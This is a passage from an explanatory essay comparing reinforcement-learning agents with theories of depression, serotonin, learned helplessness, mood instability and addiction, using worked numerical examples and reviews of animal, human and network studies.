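If someone disconnects the near socket after the robot's estimate for it has settled at 1, each unrewarded visit multiplies the estimate by 1 − α, so after n visits it is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.5, the estimate falls below 0.1 on the fourth visit. With α = 0.05, this takes 45 visits.

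A fast learner pays for its speed when rewards are noisy. Suppose the reward varies at random around a fixed average with variance σ². Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate and adds a share α of the new reward. Once the estimate has settled around the average, its own variance v no longer changes, so

v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ²

v = σ² × α/(2 − α)

| Learning rate | Visits until the estimate falls below 0.1 | Variance of the estimate, as a share of the reward's variance |
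|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.053 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 0.026 |

Noise of this size leads to bad choices. Suppose one socket gives a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 0.4. The unreliable socket is better, with an average of 0.5. But if an agent with α = 0.5 keeps visiting it, the estimate will be below 0.4 about 40% of the time, since two failures in a row take it from 0.5 to 0.125. With α = 0.05, this happens only about a tenth of the time. The slower learner therefore does better while the wiring stays the same, but much worse after it changes.

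An agent can avoid some of this trade-off by varying its learning rate. It should learn slowly while outcomes vary about as much as usual, and quickly when they start to vary more. Mainen proposes that serotonin adjusts the learning rate in roughly this way. A low learning rate suits a stable world and becomes a fault when it stays low after the world has changed.

### Serotonin neurons in mice

Mainen's laboratory had already looked for the surprise signal in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* (Matias, Lottem and colleagues, 2017). The researchers taught mice that two smells meant water was coming and two others meant nothing was. The mice learned to lick after the first pair, before the water arrived. The researchers then swapped the meanings. In eight of the twelve mice, they had added a receptor that let a drug silence serotonin neurons in the dorsal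 raphe, the brainstem region that supplies most of the forebrain's serotonin. With these neurons silenced, the mice took longer than the controls to stop licking after a smell that no longer brought water, but they learned about the smells that now brought water just as quickly.

Matias and colleagues also used a fluorescent sensor to follow the neurons' activity during a similar swap. Serotonin neurons became more active both when water arrived unexpectedly and when expected water failed to arrive, whereas dopamine neurons became more active in the first case and less active in the second. The serotonin response therefore resembled |δ|, the size of the prediction error without its sign, which fits Mainen's "oops". The response to a puff of air to the eye did not fit this pattern, because it persisted even after long training and was no stronger when the puff replaced a large reward.

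*Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty* (Grossman, Bari and Cohen, 2022) describes a possible way for the size of errors to control the speed of learning. Its model keeps a running average of the error size |δ|, called expected uncertainty, and compares the size of each new error with that average. When errors exceed the average, the learning rate rises.

Suppose a water spout delivers a drop on 90% of trials and the model's estimate is 0.9. The error is then 0.1 on nine trials in ten and 0.9 on the tenth, for an average of 0.18, so a missing drop gives an error five times the average. If a second spout delivers a drop on half of trials and the estimate is 0.5, every outcome gives an error of 0.5, so a missing drop gives only an average error. The model should therefore abandon the 90% spout faster than the 50% spout when it starts delivering less often.

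In a 2020 preprint by Grossman and colleagues, 48 thirsty mice chose between two spouts whose chances of giving water changed without warning every 20 to 35 trials. The mice switched quickly when the good spout turned bad and more slowly when a middling one did. A model with a fixed learning rate could not reproduce this difference. The researchers also recorded 66 serotonin neurons in four mice, and the firing of 35 of them tracked expected uncertainty. When they used a drug to silence serotonin neurons in three mice, the difference between the two kinds of switch shrank, as it did in a model with a variable learning rate when they held that rate constant. The drug had no such effect in four mice that lacked the receptor it acts on.

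Three mice is a very small sample. Grossman and colleagues also tried a simpler task, in which the mice licked when they expected water but made no choices. A similar share of neurons tracked uncertainty (28 of 41), but the mice's behaviour did not clearly show a changing learning rate. The signal may be present in the brain without always affecting what the animal learns.

*An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* (Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) studied the opposite intervention, activating serotonin neurons with light. The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which four mice with light-sensitive serotonin neurons and four normal mice chose between a port with a 40% chance of water and one with 10%. The original analysis had found that stimulation did not change which port the mice preferred. The reanalysis separated choices by how long the mouse had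 waited beforehand. After pauses shorter than seven seconds, mice mostly repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and switched after one that hadn't, and stimulation made no difference. After longer pauses, their choices reflected dozens of earlier trials, and outcomes that had come with stimulation influenced them more. A higher learning rate explained this better than stimulation being rewarding in itself.

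However, stimulation only raised the learning rate to that of normal mice. When not stimulated, the altered mice learned more slowly than normal ones, perhaps because of the genetic change or repeated stimulation. The experiment may therefore show that stimulation repaired a deficit, not that it improved on normal learning. That would still interest a psychiatrist, but it would be weaker evidence that serotonin sets the learning rate in a healthy brain.

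### Good news and bad news

The results from silencing serotonin neurons mostly concern outcomes that are worse than expected. The mice in the 2017 experiment kept expecting water after it had stopped coming, which in a person would look like too much hope. Grossman and colleagues also needed a varying learning rate only for disappointments. This evidence fits Mainen's injured patient, who has to give up expectations that used to be correct. The evidence is less relevant to a patient who expects nothing good after life has improved, because silencing the neurons did not slow the mice's learning about new rewards.

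Drug studies suggest that serotonin can affect learning from good outcomes too. *5-HT 2A and 5-HT 2C receptor antagonism differentially modulate reinforcement learning* describes an experiment with 36 rats in which blocking one type of serotonin receptor impaired learning from positive feedback. Blocking another type impaired reversal learning, but only after the rats had stopped repeating the old choice. *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans* reports that rats' learning rates for both rewards and punishments were highest after twelve days on the SSRI citalopram. It adds that a single dose of an SSRI can reduce serotonin signalling, so a drug's effect on learning may depend on how long the patient has taken it.

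*Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin* (Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues, 2025) is hard to reconcile with a simple link between more serotonin and faster learning. The researchers used light of two colours to control both chemicals at once in mice. The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning* describes the results. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward learning, a reward raised dopamine release and lowered serotonin release. Mice learned fastest when the researchers increased dopamine activity and reduced serotonin activity together. When they did the reverse, the mice failed to learn a conditioning task.

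The reverse treatment also made the mice drink less of the sugar water used as a reward. It may therefore have reduced how much they valued the reward, which in the notation of Huys and colleagues is a change in ρ as well as, or instead of, α. Robert Malenka, who led the study, told The Transmitter that he doubted it had revealed a general principle, because serotonin has other effects in other settings. *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex* points to further variation between regions. In mice, serotonin fibres leading to visual cortex responded more strongly to visual stimuli, and those leading to a frontal area responded more strongly to the start of movement. So although an agent can have a single learning rate, serotonin probably doesn't set one for the whole brain.

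### How far the serotonin account is disputed

Researchers have proposed many other roles for serotonin. The review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a proposal by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that brief bursts of serotonin signal a prediction error for punishments, as dopamine does for rewards. A related proposal is that the background level of serotonin tracks the average rate of punishment, and that this would make an animal less vigorous in dangerous surroundings. In 2002 Kenji Doya proposed that serotonin sets the discount factor and acetylcholine sets the learning rate. If he is right, the machine counterpart of a serotonin disorder is an agent that gives later rewards the wrong weight.

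*Serotonin predictively encodes value*, by Harkin, Grossman, Cohen and colleagues, argues that surprise and uncertainty each explain only part of what serotonin neurons do. It proposes that the neurons encode the value of the animal's current state. Grossman and Cohen also worked on the learning-rate study.

There is also evidence that animals can relearn without much serotonin. In *Preservation of Essential Odor-Guided Behaviors and Odor-Based Reversal Learning*, researchers disrupted serotonin production in the brains of adult mice, then swapped the meanings of two smells. Seven depleted mice learned the new meanings at about the same pace as eight controls. Other systems may compensate for a lasting loss of serotonin but not when a drug silences serotonin neurons for a single session, and with so few animals the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Still, if serotonin were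 essential for dropping old beliefs, there should have been a clear difference between the groups.

Researchers also dispute the separate claim that depressed people have too little serotonin. Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues reviewed the main lines of evidence in 2022 and found no consistent support for it. Sameer Jauhar and colleagues replied in 2023 that the review had serious flaws and that serotonin is clearly involved in depression. Mainen's account doesn't require a shortage, because learning could fail even if the amount of serotonin were normal. SSRIs could also still work by increasing plasticity. Iigaya and colleagues point out that SSRIs can work better in combination with cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients relearn habits. We would expect this if the drugs only made learning easier, since their effect would then depend on patients having something new to learn.

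Studies of patients' choices test this more directly, and they don't support the idea that depressed patients have a generally low learning rate. Huys and colleagues found no link between the learning rate and anhedonia, and Pike and Robinson found that patients learned slightly faster from punishments than other people did.

A faster rate for bad outcomes alone can produce lasting pessimism. Return to the socket that pays 1 half the time, and let the agent use a learning rate of 0.05 after a success and 0.15 after a failure. Its estimate settles around the point where the average upward and downward steps are equal:

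0.5 × 0.05 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.15 × V

This gives V = 0.25, half the true average of 0.5. The agent updates on every visit, but more experience won't bring its average estimate closer to the truth. Doubling both learning rates would leave that average at 0.25 and make the estimate noisier. The agent undervalues the socket because it gives too much weight to failures, but an engineer who saw only the low estimate might think it had stopped learning.

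### Networks that stop learning

In a table, the learning rate and the prediction error determine how far an estimate moves. In a neural network, the change to a weight w also depends on how much that weight affects the output:

change in w = α × δ × (∂V/∂w)

The last factor is the slope of the network's estimate V with respect to the weight. If this slope is zero, the weight does not change, however large the surprise or the learning rate.

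This can easily happen in networks whose units output zero when their total input is negative. Suppose a unit receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs x − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Since x − 2 is always negative, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so the weight update is zero, and it remains zero if the learning rate α is raised from 0.05 to 0.5. A high learning rate may have caused the problem, because one oversized update can push a unit so far that no input activates it.

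Ghada Sokar and colleagues showed in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that dormant units, whose average activity is very low compared with the rest of their layer, accumulate as agents train. One cause is that the training targets keep changing, because each target includes the agent's own current estimate of the next state's value.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues tested the consequences over very long periods in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The later tasks were generally no harder than the earlier ones, but the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear network. They also used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to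 train a simulated four-legged robot to walk while they repeatedly changed the friction between its feet and the ground. The robot learned to walk well at first but later failed to adapt to new levels of friction. As the networks lost plasticity, more of their units became inactive, their weights grew larger, and their remaining units became less varied.

Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a related failure in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Agents often store their experiences and train on each one many times, so they can train far more on their earliest experiences than on later ones. In an extreme test, the researchers let an agent collect a little experience, trained it on that experience 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training, but the agent did not recover. They also trained a fresh network on the experiences a failing agent had gathered, and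 it learned well, so the failing agent had collected the information it needed but its own network could no longer use it.

These failures outwardly resemble depression as Mainen describes it, since an agent that once adapted well now persists with behaviour that no longer suits its surroundings. They differ from a low learning rate, which slows an agent from the start but still lets it learn eventually. A network loses plasticity during training and may never catch up. A serotonin-like signal that raised α after a surprise would correct a low learning rate in a tabular agent, but it wouldn't reactivate a dead unit in a network. Loss of plasticity also impairs learning about improvements and setbacks alike, while many depressed people take in bad news well.

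In *Measure Gradients, Not Activations!* (2025), Jiashun Liu and colleagues argue that counting inactive units is a reliable diagnostic for simple networks but becomes unreliable for complex ones. They recommend measuring whether a unit's weights still receive useful updates. In psychiatric terms, this is closer to testing whether a patient can learn than to noting that the patient is quiet.

Psychology and neuroscience contributed to these discoveries, but research on depression apparently did not. In 2000 the psychologists Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph used loss of plasticity in small neural networks to explain why adults process words they learned early in life more easily than words they learned late. Nikishin and colleagues took the idea of a primacy bias from cognitive science. The closest borrowing from medicine concerns eyesight. Alessandro Achille and colleagues knew that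 a child whose vision is blurred in the first years can have poor sight for life, even after treatment. In work first posted in 2017, before Mainen's talk, they trained networks on blurred images and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never fully recovered. Clinical knowledge can therefore suggest a real fault in a machine, although in this case the knowledge came from ophthalmology rather than psychiatry.

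### Resets and antidepressants

Nikishin and colleagues dealt with the primacy bias by periodically resetting part or all of the agent's network to random weights. They kept the stored experiences, so the network could train on them again. Performance drops sharply after each reset, then recovers quickly and often ends up higher than before.

Dohare and colleagues used a gentler method, continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a small fraction of the least useful units with new random ones. A new unit initially has no effect on the output, so the swap does little immediate harm, and training can then make the unit useful. Sokar and colleagues recycle dormant units in much the same way.

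These methods can be compared to treatments for depression. Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues used the word "reset" in 2017 for what psilocybin might do to brain networks in depressed patients. There is also evidence that serotonin can restore plasticity to mature tissue. Iigaya and colleagues cite an experiment in which infusing serotonin reopened the critical period in the visual system of rodents, the stage when experience normally shapes it most strongly. After a reset, an artificial network still needs data to train on, just as a brain that has become more plastic still needs new experience to improve its beliefs.

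The comparison fails for old knowledge. A full reset erases everything in the network, and the agent can tolerate this only because it has a separate record of its experiences. Patients have no such record, and no antidepressant works by randomising their connections. Replacing a few little-used units is less drastic, but the engineer chooses them by measuring how much each contributes, and no psychiatrist can do that with a patient's neurons.

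An engineer who took Mainen's clinical theory literally would also have chosen the wrong repair, raising the learning rate when the agent became rigid. This helps if the rate was too low, but it can't revive a dead unit and may kill others. Schulz and Dayan suggested boosting how a rigid agent processes rewards, but this can't revive a dead unit either, because a larger δ multiplied by a slope of zero is still zero. Resetting the unit works because it restores the slope.

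### Learned helplessness

Some agents stop improving because they stop trying, like the robot that never turned right and so missed the repaired socket. Psychologists call a similar pattern in animals learned helplessness. In a 1967 experiment, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end the shocks by pressing a panel, while the other received the same shocks but could not stop them. The next day, each dog could escape further shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to jump, while most of the others gave up and endured the shocks. Seligman proposed learned helplessness as a model of depression.

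An agent can reach a similar state with no fault in its learning rule. Suppose pressing a lever costs 0.1 in effort and pays 1, so the agent values it at 0.9. Doing nothing is worth 0. The lever then breaks, and each press brings only the cost. After n failed presses its value is

Q = (1 − α)ⁿ − 0.1

An agent that always takes the better option stops pressing when Q falls below 0. This takes four presses with α = 0.5 and 45 with α = 0.05.

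Suppose someone repairs the lever after 20 trials. The slow learner still values it at about 0.26, so it presses again and gets its reward. The fast learner stopped pressing long before the repair, when its estimate fell to −0.04, and because it never presses again, it can't learn that the lever works. In this situation a low learning rate protects the agent, which is the opposite of what Mainen's account would suggest. If the breakdown lasts more than 45 trials, both agents stop pressing permanently.

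Exploration prevents this. If an agent still tries the lever on one trial in twenty, it will take 20 trials on average to discover that the lever has been repaired. A single success then raises the fast learner's estimate to at least 0.4, and the agent starts pressing again. Seligman, Maier and James Geer did something similar with helpless dogs in 1968, dragging them over the barrier until they began to escape by themselves. In behavioural activation, a common treatment for depression, therapists help patients schedule activities before they feel like doing them, partly so that patients can find out that some activities are still rewarding.

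Schulz and Dayan give learned helplessness as an example of how early experience can lock in behaviour that later stops being useful. But in 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that their original theory was backwards. They wrote that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged bad events, not something animals learn. Animals can learn that they have control, which then suppresses the passivity. The agent with the lever, which learns from failure that pressing is useless, illustrates the theory that Maier and Seligman have given up. The agent still needs fixing, because its fault doesn't depend on how helplessness arises in animals.

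The revised theory also complicates the case for serotonin. Maier and Seligman attribute the passivity to activity in the serotonin neurons of the dorsal raphe, but Matias and colleagues found that silencing neurons in the same region made mice less flexible. The response to the air puff, which didn't fit the surprise account, may help reconcile these findings. Matias and colleagues suggest that serotonin neurons may signal errors of control rather than prediction, since the mice couldn't avoid the puff even when they knew it was coming. They note that shocks an animal can predict but not control also activate these neurons. They had not tested the idea. If it is right, the response to the puff should shrink when the mice have a way to escape.

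Engineers discovered without the dog experiments that an agent can give up too early, and this is a standard reason for making agents explore. Jerker Denrell and James March called the same problem the "hot stove effect" in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. But the lever example leaves out the fact that the dogs learned about shocks in one apparatus and gave up in another. An agent with a separate table entry for each lever can't generalize from failure in this way, but one with a neural network can, because the failed presses change weights that it also uses to judge other levers. An engineer could test this by breaking one lever and counting how often the agent tries a new one.

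## Depression from weakened connections and from mood feedback

An agent can come to undervalue rewards even when its learning rate is normal and all its units work. Researchers have simulated two accounts of depression in which this happens. In one, the connections in a neural network keep weakening, and the agent chooses simple rewards that are easy to reach. In the other, recent surprises put the agent in a good or bad mood, which changes how large the next reward seems. Both models were meant to explain depression in patients, but they can also be used to make predictions about machines.

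### An agent with weakened connections

Neurons receive many of their signals at dendritic spines, small protrusions where other neurons connect to them. Studies of depression generally find fewer spines in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, which are important for memory and planning, and more in the amygdala and nucleus accumbens. Chalmers and colleagues imitated the loss of spines in an agent with a small neural network (*Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, 2024).

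The agent moves around a simulated room by turning left, turning right or stepping forward. It sees 25 squares at a time, each of which can hold any of four types of object, so its input is 100 ones and zeros. These feed into ten hidden units, and three outputs give the values of the three actions. The network has only 1,030 connections. The required goal is always in the same place, and reaching it brings a large reward and ends the episode. Optional goals appear in random places and bring small rewards, while touching a hazard brings a punishment. Chalmers and colleagues compare the required goal to finding food or going to work, and the optional goals to play, hobbies and friends.

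To weaken the connections, they added a term to the learning rule. Apart from a constant factor, the rule becomes

change in w = α × (δ × ∂V/∂w − λw)

The new term pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the strongest connections lose the most, but none is removed. λ sets the strength of the pull. This is weight decay, a common training technique that engineers use in small amounts to help networks handle new data. The "healthy" agent had λ = 0, and the "depressed" agent had a much higher value than engineers normally use.

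The depressed agents settled on a strategy sooner than the healthy ones, but a worse one. They reached the required goal in every episode and collected about one optional goal on the way, while healthy agents collected almost two. Chalmers and colleagues then put trained agents in specific situations and read the values from their networks. In one situation, collecting an optional goal took one extra step on the way to the required goal. The depressed agent preferred to go straight on, and all its values were lower than the healthy agent's. The researchers interpret this as anhedonia.

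In another test, they moved the agent through four positions towards a hazard that stood in front of the required goal. The healthy agent's value for stepping forward rose over the first three positions and fell only at the fourth, right before the hazard. The depressed agent's value was already falling at the second and third. The depressed agent also discounted later rewards more steeply, although both had a discount factor of 0.9.

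### Why weaker connections change the agent's choices

Chalmers and colleagues attribute these results to a loss of capacity. A weakened network can produce the behaviour needed to reach the required goal but little else, much as a depressed person might manage to go to work but give up their hobbies. In the depressed agent, the activity of most hidden units closely followed progress towards the required goal, whereas the activity of some of the healthy agent's units seemed to relate to other things. After an early burst of learning, a given prediction error also changed the weakened network less than it changed the healthy one. The researchers speculate that abnormal dopamine signals in depression may therefore result from lost connections rather than cause the illness.

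But an agent with plenty of capacity can show some of the same symptoms. Take the robot at the junction, which keeps each estimate in its own table entry, and apply weight decay to the table. An estimate now stops moving when the prediction error exactly balances the decay:

r − V = λV

V = r/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the near socket's value settles at 0.5 instead of 1, and the corridor's at 1 instead of 2. The value of turning right shrinks twice, because it depends on the corridor's already reduced value. It settles at 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, less than the near socket's 0.5, so the robot turns left. Each step back from a reward multiplies its value by γ/(1 + λ) rather than γ, which looks just like steeper discounting. If the robot instead had a reward sensitivity of 0.5, turning right would be worth 0.9 and turning left 0.5, so it would still go to the better socket.

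This may help to explain why the agent did not show the same range of symptoms when Chalmers and colleagues deleted connections at random, which reduces capacity more literally. They suggest that weight decay better represents a general decline in communication between neurons. The lower values and steeper discounting may also come mostly from weight decay's pull towards zero, but the early avoidance of the hazard probably does require a network, since entries in a table don't affect their neighbours in this way.

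### Comparison with other accounts of depression

Chalmers and colleagues also built four agents based on other accounts of depression:

- A tenth of the normal prediction error, to represent weak dopamine signals. This is mathematically the same as a tenth of the learning rate, so it also tests Mainen's suggestion about robots.
- Punishments doubled and rewards halved, to represent faster learning from bad experiences.
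- A discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9.
- More random choices.

Only the agent with weakened connections met the researchers' criteria for both anhedonia and early avoidance, although the agent with the lower discount factor also had generally lower values.

Three problems weaken the comparison. Doubling punishments changes what the agent is trying to maximise, whereas a higher learning rate for punishments only changes how fast it learns about them. The researchers tried many strengths of weight decay but describe only one setting for each alternative. They also left out an agent that is less sensitive to all outcomes, the account that Huys and colleagues favoured. It would have been the most informative alternative because it lowers values without adding to the discounting.

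The evidence that agents with weakened connections explore more is even less convincing. These agents took the action with the highest value most of the time and a random one otherwise. To measure exploration, the researchers calculated how often each agent would have chosen each action under a different rule, then compared how far these frequencies were from the healthy agent's. An unusually decisive agent would also have differed from the healthy one, so a large difference doesn't by itself show more exploration.

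Spine loss also occurs in Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, and other researchers have used related methods to simulate some of these disorders. Chalmers and colleagues ask whether lost connections matter in all of them or whether such models are too simple to capture the differences between them.

### Reversing the effect

When Chalmers and colleagues switched off the weight decay, the agent eventually returned to collecting as much reward as before. Its performance first got worse, as it does after the network resets described earlier, because the network had to reorganise itself to use the stronger connections. The researchers point out that the agent would not have recovered in an empty room, where it would have had nothing to relearn from. They suggest that a patient's surroundings may matter most just after a treatment that promotes new connections, as ketamine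 appears to do.

The model predicts that too much weight decay will make an engineered agent neglect smaller rewards, favour nearby ones and keep too far away from hazards, while still performing its main task. A simple test could miss these changes, because the depressed agent did slightly better than the healthy one in a room with only the required goal. Mild decay even improved performance in the full room, so the harm depends on the amount of decay.

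Engineers already knew that too much weight decay leaves a network too simple for its task, but they would usually look for this in the overall score. The comparison with depression gives them a reason to count side tasks as well. Dohare and colleagues found that weight decay also helped networks keep learning, so an engineer who increases it to counter loss of plasticity could produce the narrower behaviour that Chalmers and colleagues demonstrated with one very small network in one room. Apparently nobody has looked for the same set of symptoms in a large agent built for practical use.

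### How a mood can sustain itself

A weakened network undervalues rewards for as long as the weakening continues, whereas in the mood model the same reward can seem too large one day and too small the next. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, began with an experiment in which 56 people learned which slot machines were most likely to pay 25 cents. The participants then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, played new machines, and finally chose between old and new machines that paid equally often.

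People who scored high on a questionnaire linked to unstable mood preferred the new machines if they had won on the wheel and the old ones if they had lost. People with low scores showed no such bias. The wheel didn't affect anyone's estimates of how often the machines paid, so it seems to have changed how much people valued the rewards. The evidence is modest because the bias only just reached statistical significance in each of two groups, of 30 and 26 people, and the participants were mostly young volunteers rather than patients.

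Eldar and Niv turned this into a reinforcement-learning model. Radulescu and Niv (2019), in *State representation in mental illness*, give a version that is easier to calculate:

δ = (r + f × m) − V

V ← V + αδ

h ← h + η(δ − h)

m = tanh(h)

Here h is a running average of recent prediction errors, and η sets how quickly it changes. The function tanh squeezes this average into a mood m between −1 and 1. The number f sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward, the part of the first equation in brackets. If f = 0, mood has no effect. (In Eldar and Niv's original, mood multiplies the reward, and no effect corresponds to f = 1.)

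Suppose the robot keeps visiting a socket that always gives 1 point. Let α = 0.25 and η = 0.5, as in an example by Radulescu and Niv, and start with V and h at 0. The first visit is a pleasant surprise, which raises the estimate to 0.25 and the mood to 0.46. If f = 1.5, the next point counts as 1 + 1.5 × 0.46 = 1.69, which is an even bigger surprise.

| Visits | Estimate (f = 0.5) | Mood (f = 0.5) | Estimate (f = 1.5) | Mood (f = 1.5) |
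|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.81 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 1.04 | −0.05 | 0.97 | −0.75 |
| 16 | 0.99 | −0.04 | 0.26 | −0.49 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.72 | 0.45 |

The socket gives exactly 1 point on every visit. With f = 0.5, the estimate overshoots slightly and then settles at the true value. With f = 1.5, it climbs to 1.81 by the eighth visit. By then it has caught up with the inflated reward, so the pleasant surprises stop and the mood fades. A point is now less than the agent expects, which lowers the mood and makes the next point seem worse. The estimate falls to 0.26 before rising again, and its next peak comes on about the 25th visit.

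For small disturbances, the estimate fails to settle when

f > 1 + α/η − α

In this example the limit is 1.25. Lowering the learning rate α to 0.05 reduces the limit to 1.05, because expectations take longer to catch up with the mood. An engineer who lowered the learning rate to get steadier estimates could therefore cause mood swings in an agent with f = 1.2.

Eldar and Niv found similar swings in their own simulations and proposed using the model to study bipolar disorder and cyclothymia, a milder condition with repeated highs and lows. But patients' mood cycles usually take months, and the experiment covered a single win or loss. Radulescu and Niv suggest that the model could also produce lasting depression without the highs if a bad mood affected rewards more strongly than a good one.

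### Moods in engineered agents

A mood that affects learning can be useful. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an animal that feeds from many fruit trees. In spring, all the trees improve together, and learning about each one separately would be slow. After several pleasant surprises, a good mood makes the animal raise its expectations of the next tree faster. The table shows a small version of this benefit. With f = 0.5, the robot's estimate reached 0.86 after four visits, whereas without a mood it would have reached only 0.68.

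Engineers use a similar technique, also called momentum, to train neural networks. Many training methods combine each new change to the weights with a running average of earlier changes. This speeds up steady progress but can make the weights overshoot and oscillate if the average counts for too much. Engineers therefore knew about this kind of instability independently of psychiatry. The mood model adds the hypothesis that it could also occur in how an agent evaluates its rewards.

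The model predicts mood swings only in agents that have something resembling a mood. A common engineering practice has nearly the opposite effect. It divides rewards by a running measure of their recent size, so a run of large rewards makes the next one count for less. But some designers give agents emotions. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) surveys such work and notes that the subject had already received attention for nearly 20 years. *Normative Feeling* (2024) describes simulated agents whose moods evolve under social influences such as punishment, and it takes its idea of mood from Eldar's work. However, it bases mood on the average energy an agent has recently gained or lost, not on prediction errors. An agent that steadily gained a lot of energy would stay in a good mood and never become disappointed, so this isn't a test of Eldar and Niv's loop.

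Apparently nobody has tested for the loop in an agent built for practical use. A simple test would be to change a reward once, then hold it constant and see whether the agent's estimate settles. The initial change is essential because, in Eldar and Niv's simulations, an agent that already expected the right reward stayed stable even when f was high.

### Disappointment and pessimism

The mood model also complicates the link between depression and learning from bad news. Eldar and colleagues propose that low mood can result from learning too slowly from bad outcomes. For example, suppose a socket gives a reward of 1 half the time and mood doesn't affect how rewards are perceived. If the agent's learning rate is 0.15 after a success and 0.05 after a failure, its estimate settles around 0.75. The true average is 0.5, so rewards fall short of the estimate by 0.25 on average and the agent's mood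 stays low. Swapping the learning rates produces the pessimistic agent from the previous section, which expects only 0.25. Its rewards exceed its estimate by 0.25 on average, so according to this model it should be in a good mood.

Henri Vandendriessche and colleagues propose that depressed patients learn more like the pessimistic agent. They asked 30 patients and 26 other people to choose repeatedly between two symbols, each of which won or lost a point. In a "rich" version, one symbol won 60% of the time and the other 90%. In a "poor" version, the rates were 10% and 40%. The patients learned less well in the poor version, and the researchers attributed this to a higher learning rate for losses than for wins.

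*Simulating Depression with Reinforcement Learning* (Dunsky, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested eight alternatives to this explanation with groups of 1,000 simulated agents. The alternatives varied how the agents learned, how much they explored, what they expected at the start and how much they valued rewards, but none included a mood. Only two reproduced the pattern well, and both still used two learning rates. One switched between the rates based on the sign of the prediction error. Every outcome in this task is +1 or −1, so a win is always better than expected and a loss always worse, which makes this alternative mathematically identical to the original. The other switched based on regret, meaning whether the agent had passed over the option it valued most.

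The thesis is weak evidence against the remaining explanations. Dunsky judged the fit by eye and mostly compared the agents with the earlier model rather than with the patients. The regret model is hard to interpret because the thesis assigns the two learning rates one way in its formula and the opposite way in its overview of the models. The explanation based on lower reward sensitivity failed mainly because the simulated healthy agents, whose sensitivity was normal, did worse in the poor version than in the rich one. The depressed agents that undervalued wins chose correctly about 77% of the time in the rich version and 65% in the poor one, fairly close to the original model's 80% and just under 65%.

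To tell the explanations apart, Dunsky recommends tasks with more options, rewards of different sizes or delayed rewards. With a machine, an engineer could also record the prediction errors directly. The errors will be negative on average in an agent that learns too slowly from failure and positive in one that learns too quickly from it, even if both keep making poor choices.

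## Addiction and the corruption of reward

The pessimistic agent keeps getting pleasant surprises because it gives too much weight to failures. In the best-known reinforcement-learning model of addiction, the surprises come from a drug, and learning never removes them. Behzadan and his colleagues adapted this model for an agent that plays Snake, but their version differs in an important way.

### A prediction error that learning can't cancel

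Many addictive drugs raise dopamine levels, cocaine directly and nicotine and heroin indirectly. If dopamine carries the prediction error, each dose affects learning as if it had been better than expected, even when the user expected exactly that dose. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, put this into the temporal-difference error. In the notation used for the robot, and leaving out his treatment of delays, the error becomes

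δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where D is the dopamine surge from the drug. The equation has to be read as applying only when the agent takes the drug. (Redish writes that it reduces to the ordinary error when D = 0, but taken literally it would then remove every negative error.)

Suppose the near socket delivers a drug as well as its 1 point, with D = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The maximum in Redish's equation keeps the error from falling below 0.1, so every visit raises the estimate by at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, however high it already is. If D were added to the error instead, the estimate would stop rising at 1.1, and the drug would be no different from a slightly larger reward.

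| Visits | Estimate without the drug | Estimate with D simply added | Estimate with Redish's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 23 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 10.77 |

Turning right, toward the far socket, is still worth 1.8. The value of turning left passes 1.8 on the 103rd visit to the near socket. If the robot turns left only when it explores, on about one run in twenty, this takes about 2,000 runs. From then on it prefers the near socket, even though that socket is worse, and each visit strengthens the preference. After 200 visits to the near socket, the far socket would have to give about 3 points for the robot to prefer it again, and after 1,000 visits about 12.

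Redish's own simulations behaved similarly. The drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025, so the reward explained early use and the surge gradually produced the addiction. When the drug became more expensive, agents cut back on it less than they did on natural rewards. Experienced agents chose the drug more often than less experienced ones, but a large enough alternative could still compete with it. Redish suggests that this may be why vouchers help some people stop using cocaine but not everyone, and he expects them to work best early on.

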